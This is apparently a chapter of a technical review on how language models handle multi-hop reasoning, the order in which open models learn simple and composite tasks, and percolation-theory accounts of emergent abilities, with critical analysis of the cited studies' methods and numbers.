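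This shortcut works because chains can merge. Suppose a relation assigns each of 200 people a randomly chosen boss. Some people share a boss, so only about 126 people can be the answer after one step. After ten such relations, only about 32 can be, so the last relations alone narrow the answer considerably, wherever the chain began. To prevent this, the researchers made every relation one-to-one, so that no two people led to the same person and all 200 answers remained possible. The results up to 22 hops come from this corrected dataset. Chains could also merge through Yao and colleagues' random links, but changing the bridge entities affected their network's answers, so it was not relying only on the last relations.

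### How written reasoning turns depth into length

Written reasoning reuses layers in a similar way. When a model writes "Mary Shelley", the name becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. The model can then look up her birthplace in its lower layers, as it would for a one-hop question. A ten-hop question takes ten lookups in sequence, each of which can use all the layers, so additional hops require more text but not a deeper network.

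Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gives a very simple example of a two-hop question. The prompt states three people's birth years, then introduces three more people and matches each of them to someone in the first group who has the same birth year. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Asking first who shares that person's birth year would split the problem into two one-hop questions. Allen-Zhu also notes that a model able to take two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep in the same number of steps.

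In 2025 results, models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, correctly reported a directly stated year at least 99 per cent of the time. On the two-hop version, without writing out their reasoning, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored clearly above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They scored about 50 per cent, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

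A model can still make mistakes in the steps it writes out, and if it never corrects them, the success rates of the steps multiply, as they do for separate skills.

### Depth as a predictor in deployed models

Tests of deployed models in 2026 show that the number of reasoning steps strongly affects whether they succeed when they must answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions about real facts, such as atomic numbers and prize winners, chosen so that models were unlikely to answer correctly by guessing or by recalling a memorised combination of facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families on facts they knew individually.

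Researchers have also measured accuracy when models can work in steps. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning on four-hop multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions by looking up linked documents.

| Test and date | Model | How it answers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
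|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, January 2026 | GPT-4 | Immediately | 9.7% | 3.9% | Near chance | – |
| Same test | Claude Opus 4 | Immediately | 31% | 7% | Near chance | – |
| Same test | Gemini 3 Pro | Immediately | 60% | 34% | Near chance | – |
| *ImplicitHop*, October 2026 | Three model families | Immediately, from memory | 37–64% | – | At most 12% | – |
| *Omanic*, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Immediately | – | – | 49% | – |
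| Same test | GPT-5.4 | With written reasoning | – | – | 71% | – |
| *Clean Scores*, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | As an agent | 100% | 93% | 76% | 67% |

Within each test, accuracy falls as the number of reasoning steps increases. Scores from different rows are not directly comparable, because the questions and the chance of guessing correctly differ. Newer models can handle more steps. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a later post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering such questions without written reasoning, though still poor at some of them.

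These comparisons don't show that models gain each extra hop suddenly, because the models differ in size, data and training, and the scores average over many kinds of fact. Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose smoothly as more filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, was added to the prompt before the answer. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46 to 60 per cent even though it contained no reasoning. A model near its limit can therefore answer only some questions with a given number of hops, and how many can depend on the prompt.

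The number of reasoning steps alone does not reliably predict success across different kinds of question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that the best models of late 2024 combined two known facts about 80 per cent of the time when the entity linking them was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. Success also depends on whether the facts are in the prompt or must be recalled from memory. In October 2026, the three model families in *ImplicitHop* scored at least 94 per cent on three-hop questions when the prompt contained the facts, far better than they did on two-hop questions from memory. Yet the same models succeeded only 9 to 40 per cent of the time when asked to name a point two links away in an artificial graph.

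Models that reason in writing or use tools can still lose accuracy as the number of steps grows. *VAKRA* (August 2026) tested models that call software tools and found that every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as chains grew longer. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (June 2026), a study of 301 questions about health records, accuracy fell with the number of hops at a similar rate whether or not the model reasoned at length first. In *SpatialChain* (October 2026), by contrast, models that answered questions about the positions of objects in images were on average 1.9 percentage points more accurate on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. Recognising each relation in the image seems to have been harder than combining the relations.

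Real questions also make it hard to separate the number of hops from the difficulty of each hop. In *Omanic*, the last step was the hardest even when the models received the correct answers to the earlier steps. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 66 per cent on it, compared with 85 to 87 per cent on the others. Part of the apparent effect of adding hops therefore came from the harder final step. Combining the steps also caused errors. When the models could answer all four parts of a question separately, they got the whole question right only about 60 per cent of the time if they answered immediately. Written reasoning added 22 percentage points on these questions, but almost nothing on questions where the models got three of the four parts wrong.

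## The order in which 91 simple and combined tasks are learned in open language models

To find out whether a language model learns individual skills before it learns to combine them, researchers need checkpoints from its training run and tasks whose component skills they know. Tests of the finished model can show which combinations it lacks, but not the order in which it learned the skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues gave 91 small tasks to checkpoints of openly released language models and recorded when each model first passed a fixed score on each task. They call this point the task's emergence, whether the score rises suddenly or gradually. The study therefore tests the order in which models learn skills, but gives little evidence about how abruptly they learn them.

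### The tasks, the models and the hypothesis

The 53 simple tasks include copying a string of letters, capitalizing a letter, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital, and finding a fact in a short passage. The 38 composite tasks chain two or three such operations. One is to give the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". Another is to translate a Spanish word into English and spell it backwards, so "hola" becomes "olleh". Each prompt includes solved examples of the task, and an answer counts only if it matches exactly.

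The nine models have 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They are three OLMo-2 models, one OLMo-3 model, three Pythia models, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training, although the Pythia runs stop at 300 billion. They give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart.

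Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order that reflects how the skills build on one another. It has three parts:

1. **Compositional ordering:** a model learns a composite task no earlier than any of its parts.
2. **Stability across models:** different models learn the tasks in a similar order.
3. **Representational alignment:** tasks that a model represents in similar ways internally have similar learning curves.

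The first part goes beyond the quantization model, which orders skills by how often the training text requires them.

### Composite tasks that arrive before their parts

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task passed the threshold no earlier than either of its parts. It passed before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. If every order of a composite and its two parts were equally likely, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times, so the order is far from random. But the 22 exceptions, or 29 per cent of cases, are too many to say that models always learn the parts first.

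The paper does not explain how it arrived at 76 cases. Its stated plan was to check every combination of composite, part and model, which would give at least 684 cases.

The usual order is also only weak evidence that a model has to learn the parts first. If a model gets 90 per cent on one part and 85 per cent on the other, with independent errors, it should get about 77 per cent on the composite. It would then have passed an 80 per cent threshold on both parts but not on the composite. Because the product of two scores can never exceed either score, the composite would come last even if the model had learned everything in parallel.

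The exceptions suggest that models sometimes solve a composite task without having learned its supposed parts. All three composites that were learned before either part involve finding a first letter. The published example of the simple first-letter task uses a whole phrase as input, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, such as "AFGHANISTAN", which may be easier.

A later study that reused the tasks gives similar evidence. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text. At least one model reached 80 per cent on 17 of the tasks, including giving the last letter of a reversed word but not reversing a word. The last letter of a reversed word is the first letter of the original, so a model can skip the reversal. Similarly, a model can give "c" as the first letter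 of the plural of "child" without knowing the plural. Liu and colleagues stress that the parts of a task describe how they designed it, not necessarily how a model computes it.

### How far the models agree

Liu and colleagues compared the order in which each pair of models learned the tasks, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early in all the models. Changing the case of letters came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally many harder tasks.

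The paper lists nine models, which make 36 pairs, but it reports 45 pairs. Its table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. Leaving that model out changes the mean correlation only slightly, to 0.82, and doesn't affect the range.

The choice of threshold matters much more. Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, which a model passes when it reaches a given fraction of its own best score on the task. This table covers the 36 pairs:

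| When a model counts as having learned a task | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It first scores above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| It scores above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| It reaches half of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| It reaches 80% of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues think relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. A model whose best translation score is 10 per cent reaches half of that score at 5 per cent, when it can barely translate. They argue that a fixed threshold marks the point at which the model can do the task.

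This defence is reasonable, but a fixed threshold also mixes timing with difficulty. If models start improving early on a task but progress slowly, they may reach 80 per cent later than on a task where they start late but improve quickly. Tasks that a model never learns are also tied for last place, so two models that fail the same hard tasks will appear to agree on their order, though neither learned them. The high correlations therefore show that models become competent at these tasks in a similar order, but they are weaker evidence that models start improving in a similar order, which matters more for explaining sudden gains.

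Some of the tests are also very short, including three logic tasks with only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guessed afresh at each of 20 checkpoints would have about a one-in-three chance of scoring above 80 per cent at least once on any one of them. The rule requiring scores above 80 per cent at three checkpoints in a row largely removes this problem, and the mean correlation under that rule is still 0.79.

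The order stays similar even when the training data differ. Amber's data is mostly ordinary language and Crystal's contains much more code, yet the orders in which they learn the tasks have a correlation of 0.87 at the 80 per cent threshold. If frequency determines the order, these skills must have similar relative frequencies in both datasets. Liu and colleagues did not measure those frequencies, so the result could also mean that some tasks are harder for any transformer.

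Cheng and colleagues trained four models on the same web text, but first trained three of them on artificial data: logical derivations, nested brackets, or procedures such as sorting. The model trained first on logic reached a mean accuracy of 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model trained only on web text. The orders in which the models learned the tasks still correlated at 0.56 to 0.90 between pairs of models. Each correlation is based on only 10 to 15 tasks and one run per model, so the differences between pairs may be due to chance. But the results suggest that faster learning need not change the order much.

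### Function vectors

The third part of the hypothesis needs a way to measure how similarly a model represents two tasks. Liu and colleagues adapt a method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) by Todd, Li and colleagues. A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from inside a language model, that can make the model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. Todd and colleagues extract it as follows:

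1. Give the model many prompts with solved examples of a task, such as words and their opposites. Record the average output of each attention head at the last token, just before the model answers.
2. Give it prompts in which the answers are shuffled among the examples, so that it can't easily tell what the task is.
3. In these shuffled prompts, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
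4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

They kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They then added the vector to the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, while the model read a single word with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J, and from 8 to 84 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The tests used only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

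A simpler method averages the whole hidden state over many prompts instead of selecting heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes function vectors from "task vectors", which come from the hidden state. In GPT-J, the averaged hidden state raised accuracy to only 9.5 per cent on prompts without examples. On prompts with shuffled examples, it raised accuracy from 39 to 80 per cent, while the function vector raised it to 91 per cent.

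Liu and colleagues tried both methods on each model and chose the one whose vectors were more consistent within a task, more distinct between tasks, and easier to rebuild for a composite task from the vectors of its parts. They used averaged hidden states for eight of the nine models, so most of their "function vectors" are of the type that had much weaker effects in GPT-J. These vectors may still measure similarity well, but similar vectors don't prove that two tasks use the same mechanism. Two tasks might have similar hidden states just because their answers are both in capitals.

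### Predicting one learning curve from the others

To test the link between representations and learning, Liu and colleagues left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy curve from those of the other tasks. They first scaled every vector to the same length and calculated the similarity of each pair of tasks:

K(v_i, v_j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The prediction for the missing task c at training step t is then

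â_c(t) = k_c · (K + λI)^(−1) · y_t

Here y_t lists the accuracies of the other tasks at that step, K contains their similarities to one another, k_c contains their similarities to the missing task, and I is the identity matrix. The small constant λ stops the method, called kernel ridge regression, from relying too heavily on any one task.

The weights on the other tasks do not depend on t, so the predicted curve is a fixed weighted sum of the other tasks' curves. Suppose the missing task has a similarity of 0.8 to task A and 0.2 to task B, and A and B are almost unrelated. If the model scores 90 per cent on A and 10 per cent on B, the prediction is close to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent.

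For 26 composite tasks, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across the nine models. The predicted accuracy was wrong by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, R² was 0.99 and the average error was under 2 points for French-to-English translation in capitals, but R² was only 0.51 for translation in the other direction.

These R² values overstate how good the predictions are. They are squared correlations, which measure whether two curves have similar shapes but ignore differences in height. Most of the curves rise during training, so even unrelated tasks can have a high R². Liu and colleagues don't compare their predictions with a simple baseline, such as the average curve of all the other tasks.

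The method also can't predict when a future model will gain an ability that no model has yet. To obtain the vector for a task, Liu and colleagues use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task at least sometimes. The formula then uses the other tasks' scores from the same step, so it can only reconstruct how a skill developed.

Liu and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 composites from the test because accuracy on them barely changed. These composites involve reversing a word, and accuracy on them usually stayed at zero throughout training. The models may have been unable to reverse words at all, or they may have been able to do each part but failed to combine them, as happens with some multi-hop questions.

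### Evidence for independent and dependent skills

The learning order fits models in which combined tasks depend on simple ones, but it also fits models in which skills are independent. If a network learns independent skills in order of how common they are, it should still learn most combined tasks late, because French translations in capitals are rarer in ordinary text than either French translations or capitals. Ziming Liu and colleagues, a separate group that developed the Domino model, found the same ambiguity in parity tasks.

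A further result seems to support dependence. When Emmy Liu and colleagues predicted the composite curves from simple tasks alone, the error rose in every model, on average from about 11 to 24 percentage points. They call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composites have something in common that their parts don't share. That common factor may be an extra delay while the model learns to combine skills it already has.

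But multiplication could produce the same result. If a model scores 50 per cent on each of two parts, the product is 25 per cent, and at 90 per cent on each it is 81 per cent. A fixed weighted sum of the two scores can't match both values, so the method would make errors even if the composite score were exactly the product of the two. Other composites would reduce these errors because their curves already have this bent shape.

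The exceptions to the expected order are evidence against a strict version of the dependent-skills model, in which a network can never learn a composite before its parts. They conflict less with the theory of Minniti and colleagues, whose networks also learned some composites before their parts when the composites were easy and common enough. Exact-match scoring can't reveal the halfway pause that their theory predicts, because a model that answers "running" instead of "RUNNING" gets no credit for knowing the verb form.

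Checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart also cannot show whether any of these gains are sudden. Induction heads can form within the first 5 billion tokens, so a sudden gain in copying could be over before the second checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues saved checkpoints less than 2 billion tokens apart, which would show much more precisely when a gain happened.

Even closely spaced checkpoints would not prove that one skill depends on another. Proving this would take an experiment like the one in which Michaud and colleagues removed the simpler parity tasks from training. For language models, researchers could train matched models with and without text that exercises one simple task, such as words in capitals, and measure how much later the models without that text learn the combined tasks.

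## Percolation: a transformer learning which words can go together

Lubana and colleagues trained a transformer on an artificial language in which only certain words can go together. To predict when it would learn which combinations are allowed, they used percolation theory, a branch of physics and mathematics that studies the point at which scattered links join many small clusters into one large one.

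### Percolation on a two-sided graph

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a bipartite graph, the nodes fall into two groups, and every link runs from one group to the other. Here, one group contains entities, such as "man", and the other contains properties, such as "stoic". A link means that the two words appear together in the training text.

Suppose a network is trained on text that mentions a man walking, a stoic man, a lawyer walking and a telephone ringing. Each of these pairings links two words. The text never mentions a stoic lawyer, but a path connects "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walk" and "man". No path connects "lawyer" to "ring". A network that used these paths to decide which words fit together would accept "stoic lawyer" and reject "ringing lawyer".

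Lubana and colleagues express this with a matrix D, which has a row for each entity, a column for each property and a 1 for each pair that appears in the text. The product DDᵀD counts the three-link routes from each entity to each property, including routes that double back. Each cell below gives the entry in D, followed by the entry in DDᵀD.

| Entity | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
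| lawyer | 1 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| telephone | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The entry for "stoic lawyer" rises from 0 to 1, while the entry for "ringing lawyer" stays at 0. Multiplying by DDᵀ again adds two links to each route.

Now take |E| entities and |K| properties, and let each possible link exist with probability p. An entity then has p|K| links on average, and a property has p|E|. Starting from one entity, its links lead to p|K| properties, and each of those leads to about p|E| further entities. One round trip therefore turns one entity into

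p²·|E|·|K|

new ones. If this number is below 1, the search soon dies out and the cluster stays small. If it is above 1, the search can keep growing until it has reached a sizeable share of the graph. The percolation threshold is where it equals 1:

p_c = 1/√(|E||K|)

There are |E||K| possible links, so the expected number at the threshold is p_c·|E||K| = √(|E||K|). The argument ignores loops, which are rare while clusters are small.

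With 90 entities and 1,800 properties, there are 162,000 possible pairs, and the threshold comes when about 402 of them, or 0.25 per cent, are linked. At that point, each entity has 4.5 links on average and each property has 0.22, so most properties have none.

Above the threshold, let x be the share of entities in the large cluster and y the share of properties. An entity stays outside the cluster only if none of its links leads to a property inside it. In a very large graph, this gives

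x = 1 − e^(−ay) and y = 1 − e^(−bx)

where a and b are the average numbers of links per entity and per property. Solving these equations for the example gives the following shares.

| Links | Entities in the cluster | Properties in the cluster | Pairs joined by a path in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 443 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 503 | 55% | 14% | 8% |
| 604 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
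| 805 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 2,012 | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Percolation theory therefore predicts a kink rather than a jump. Just above the threshold, the cluster's share of the nodes grows in proportion to the number of links added beyond the threshold, which physicists call a second-order transition. The share of connected pairs grows even more slowly at first, because it is the product of two small shares. In a graph with only 90 entities, random variation also blurs the kink.

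### A definition of emergence in three parts

Physicists track a transition with an order parameter, a quantity that measures how far a particular structure has formed. In percolation, this is the size of the largest cluster. Lubana and colleagues argue that research on neural networks needs similar measures, and they build their definition of emergence around this idea. An ability is emergent along an axis of scale if:

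1. performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the ability;
2. performance on several tasks improves nonlinearly at the same time;
3. the network learns a structure in the process that generates the data, this structure helps it learn the ability, and nonlinear progress in the ability directly correlates with the learning of the structure.

The second condition makes this definition of emergence much narrower than one that counts any sudden gain. A single subtask in the multitask parity experiment improves abruptly, but it wouldn't count as emergent because learning it doesn't help with any other subtask. The definition is also useful in practice, because once researchers know which structure several tasks share, they can write a test for it and use that test to anticipate when a model in another training run will improve on those tasks.

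The terms "nonlinear" and "structure" are both loose. Almost every learning curve is nonlinear, and a curve that looks straight when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps bends when plotted against the number of steps. Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave "structure" informal, so it can mean anything from a pair of attention heads to the whole grammar of a language. Also, a correlation between structure and ability doesn't show that one causes the other.

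### An artificial language with rules about meaning

The language has two structures for a network to learn. A context-free grammar produces a sequence of parts of speech, such as adjective, subject, adverb, verb, preposition, adjective, object. Type constraints limit which words can fill those places together. In English, they would allow "tall man slowly walked to small library" but not the same sentence with a telephone as its subject. The real vocabulary consists of labels such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496", so the network can learn which words fit together only from the sentences.

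The main experiment divides 900 entities and 18,000 properties equally among 10 classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Any property in a class counts as valid for any entity in that class, but the training sentences use only 15 per cent of these pairs, chosen at random. Each entity therefore appears in training with about 270 of its 1,800 valid properties.

The language has two kinds of type constraint. Descriptive constraints determine which properties a sentence can attribute to an entity, and relative constraints determine which subjects and objects can go with a verb. The language has only 200 verbs, so the network sees each verb far more often than each descriptive property.

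The network trains on three tasks:

- **Free generation** (80 per cent of the data): write any valid sentence.
- **Unscrambling** (10 per cent): put the shuffled words of a sentence back in order.
- **Conditional generation** (10 per cent): write a valid sentence that contains certain given words.

Lubana and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer. Training ran for up to 100,000 steps, with 128 newly generated sentences per step, and the results were averaged over three seeds. The network almost never saw the same sentence twice, so the number of different sentences it had seen grew with the number of training steps.

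### Three phases of learning

The network learned grammar first, and began to write grammatical sentences within about 100 steps. At the same point, it began to put more individual words in the right place when unscrambling, but it still did poorly on unscrambling whole sentences and on conditional generation.

The network learned **relative constraints** next, at about 1,000 steps, just as grammatical accuracy first reached its maximum. Accuracy on these constraints rose from almost zero to almost perfect, and the loss fell sharply on all three tasks. Shortly afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation improved suddenly on every measure. In unscrambling, nearly all of this gain came from sentences built around a verb, which the network can unscramble without having learned which descriptions fit an entity.

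Descriptive constraints took much longer to learn. Accuracy stayed slightly above 10 per cent, the score for guessing at random among ten classes, for roughly the first 10,000 steps. It then climbed steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching 30 to 35 per cent. Unscrambling and conditional generation started a similar climb slightly later.

Lubana and colleagues argue that memorisation alone can't explain the final score. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so by step 10,000 the network has been trained on about 320,000 of them, spread across 243,000 possible training pairs. They estimate that if the network needs four exposures to memorise a pair, memorisation plus guessing would give a score of about 15 per cent. By the same formula, memorising every training pair would give only 25 per cent.

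That ceiling makes sense if the test pairs come from the whole class. But in free generation the network generates the pair itself, so it could score higher by using only pairs it has memorized. A better test is the probability it assigns to sentences that the researchers supply. The network gave sentences with pairs from the training data only very slightly higher probability than sentences with pairs drawn from the whole class. It gave much lower probability to sentences that broke the type constraints, although this comparison doesn't separate descriptive constraints from relative ones.

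The three phases largely fit the definition, since several tasks improve soon after the network learns a structure they share. Changing the number of descriptive properties provides stronger evidence than timing alone. With more properties, the network learned the grammar and the relative constraints at the same points as before, but it learned the descriptive constraints and how to unscramble descriptive sentences later. Delaying one structure therefore delayed the task that depends on it but not the others.

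### Testing the square root

Lubana and colleagues propose that the third phase begins when the pairs seen in training pass the percolation threshold. Each class needs about 402 links, so the ten classes together need about 4,025. Applying the formula to the whole language gives the same total, √(900 × 18,000). Each training step contains roughly the same number of descriptive sentences, so the start of the phase should move in proportion to √|K| if the number of entities stays fixed.

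They trained networks on 16 versions of the language, with 14,800 to 38,800 descriptive properties, and divided the number of steps by √|K| before plotting each curve. If the prediction is correct, all the curves should bend at the same point on the new axis. The curves for accuracy on descriptive constraints did, and the curves for the probability the network gave to valid properties approximately did. The same scaling worked with 1,800 entities and with only two classes.

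These results support the prediction, but the test cannot distinguish well between similar exponents. The largest version has 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so square-root scaling predicts a delay only 1.6 times as long. For the probability measure, exponents between 0.5 and 1 looked plausible, and 0.5 aligned the bends best. The researchers also rescaled the vertical axis for some measures, giving them another quantity to adjust. Each comparison varied only the number of properties, so the predicted dependence on the number of entities was not tested.

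The number of steps is a bigger problem. With about 32 descriptive sentences per step, the network passes 4,025 links by about step 130, before it has learned the relative constraints, but the third phase doesn't begin until around step 10,000.

Requiring several sightings of each pair would fix the timing but not the scaling. If a pair counts as a link only after four sightings, the network reaches the threshold at about step 7,300, close to the observed start. But the number of steps then grows approximately as

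|K|^(1 − 1/(2R))

where R is the number of sightings required. With R = 1, the exponent is 0.5. With R = 4, it is 0.875, or about 0.85 when calculated exactly for the range in the experiment. The table compares the delays that several explanations predict between the smallest and largest versions of the language.

| Explanation | Exponent of \|K\| | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation, one sighting per pair | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
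| Inference only from three-link paths | 0.67 | 1.9 times |
| Percolation, four sightings per pair | 0.85 | 2.3 times |
| Each property seen a fixed number of times | 1 | 2.6 times |

Unscrambling descriptive sentences doesn't fit any of these explanations. Its starting point scaled as |K|^1.5, so it grew by a factor of 4.2 across the same range. A second estimate, made by fitting two straight lines to each curve and finding where they meet, gave an exponent of 1.4. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They couldn't explain either value, but suspect that learning the grammar and type constraints interacts with learning to unscramble.

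If unscrambling had depended only on the network learning the descriptive constraints, both should have moved by the same factor. During unscrambling, the rank of the correct property among all candidates still roughly followed the square root, even though accuracy followed the 1.5 power. This suggests that the network's knowledge and its ability to use it develop separately.

The attention patterns suggest one possible cause of delay. To choose a property that fits the subject, the network has to carry information about the subject to the word just before the property. In descriptive sentences that word is the linking verb, which attended only weakly to the subject until after about step 30,000. The network may therefore have had enough data long before it formed the attention pattern needed to use it, a delay that percolation theory would not explain because it covers only the data.

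### Why a path should imply a link

In the artificial language, inferring a link from a path is always correct because every entity in a class can take every property in that class. Real categories have exceptions. Penguins have feathers and lay eggs, as robins do, but they can't fly as robins can. A network that followed enough paths through ordinary text would eventually link almost every entity to almost every property.

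The training data don't reward this inference either. For each entity, 85 per cent of the properties in its class never appear with it, so a network that matched the training distribution perfectly would give those pairs zero probability and fail the test. Any generalisation must therefore come from how the network learns or from its limited size.

One plausible mechanism is that the network represents similar words with similar vectors. If "man" and "lawyer" often appear with the same properties, training pushes their vectors in similar directions, and what the network learns about one affects its predictions for the other. This requires the two words to share many properties, and one long path through other words would not be enough. Networks often fail even to combine two known facts in a single pass, so long chains of inference seem unlikely here, unless they develop gradually as the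 vectors change during training.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their correspondence with percolation is exact only if the network can follow paths of any length. After n extra rounds of inference, an entity reaches about

(links per entity)^(n+1) × (links per property)^n

properties. With n = 1, the network can use only three-link paths. To reach most of the 1,800 properties in the example class, it then needs about 3,000 links instead of 402. The required number of links also grows as |K|^(2/3) instead of |K|^(1/2). The experiment's range is too narrow to separate these two exponents with much confidence.

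At least two other explanations also predict square-root scaling. One comes from community detection, the problem of sorting nodes into groups using only their links. Lubana and colleagues note that the number of links needed to detect the groups scales like the percolation threshold. On this account, the network learns which class each word belongs to instead of following paths.

The other is a version of the birthday problem, which is to find how many people it takes before two are likely to share a birthday. L random links produce about L²/(2|K|) pairs of entities that share a property. At L = √(|E||K|), that is |E|/2 pairs, or 45 pairs among the 90 entities in the example, so each entity shares a property with one other on average. A network that only compared entities two at a time could therefore begin to find useful similarities at the same number of links, even if no large cluster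 had formed.

The square root alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A better experiment would split a class into two halves that share no links, while keeping the total number of links the same. If the network generalised within each half but not between them, that would show that connections matter. Path-following and pairwise comparison both predict this result, so distinguishing between them would require another test, with long paths but few shared properties.

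The shape of the curve partly supports the percolation account. The account correctly predicts that learning the descriptive constraints starts with a kink. But in the idealised graph, doubling the number of links from the threshold connects a third of all pairs, whereas the network's accuracy rises by only about 15 to 20 percentage points as training continues for up to ten times as long. The percolation model also doesn't cover the most sudden gain in the experiment, which is on relative constraints.

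### Later percolation theories

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) applies a similar idea to skills. In its model, two skills are linked if the training text combines them often enough and the model has learned their prerequisites. The number of links grows with training compute until most skills suddenly belong to one connected component. Harder skills need more evidence for each link, so their component forms later. A task that needs skills at several levels could improve in several jumps with plateaus between them.

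Nayak and Varshney assume that if the text combines skill A with B and B with C, the model can combine A with C. This is the most doubtful step in their theory. They offer no experiment to show that networks do this, and the failures on two-hop questions suggest that it isn't automatic. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also uses the largest component of a random skill graph, in a theory of how models use computation when answering questions.

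*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation for a different purpose, to model the data itself. The nodes are possible data points on a high-dimensional grid, and neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer for both. The density of links is a fixed property of the data, so a network doesn't cross the threshold during training.

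At the threshold, the data form separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Brill treats each cluster as one of Michaud and colleagues' quanta, which offers a reason for the unequal skill frequencies assumed in their model. Above the threshold, one cluster dominates, and the network improves by approximating a single function ever more finely. In both cases, the average loss falls smoothly. Brill suggests that useful datasets lie near the threshold because data far below it allow little generalisation, while data far above it depend on too many variables to be learned efficiently.

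For data at the threshold, the theory predicts that an ideal learner's loss falls as the amount of data to the power −0.5. A reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla results gave an exponent of about −0.37. Brill takes the difference to mean that language models could use data more efficiently, but it could also mean that the theory doesn't describe language. The experiments that matched the theory used simulated clusters and a nearest-neighbour method that was given each point's cluster, so they tested the theory's mathematics more than whether it describes real data.

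*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) trains neural networks on similar clusters. Each cluster contains smaller clusters at many levels, and a hidden value at each level contributes to the answer. Linear probes recovered these values more accurately from the networks' internal activity than from the raw input. The experiment shows that the networks represent this structure, but it doesn't test whether they learn it suddenly. The data contain no text and no features built from smaller parts.

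### The missing test on natural text

Lubana and colleagues leave a test on the Pythia checkpoints to future work, and Brill also leaves the search for percolation clusters in natural data to future work. Zhao describes a broader version in which the nodes are regularities of grammar or concepts, and an ability appears once the nodes it needs are connected. To test this on a language model, researchers would have to define the nodes and links, then count the links in the training text.

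Natural text may not have a clear threshold. For uneven graphs, Lubana and colleagues give the formula

p_c = √(⟨k⟩₁⟨k⟩₂ / (⟨k(k−1)⟩₁⟨k(k−1)⟩₂))

where k is the number of possible links from a node, the angle brackets mean an average, and the subscripts refer to the two groups. A few nodes with a huge number of links make the denominator very large and the threshold very low. Common words may play this role in real text. In some graphs of this kind, the cluster also grows as the square of the excess over the threshold, or even more gently, so there is no kink.

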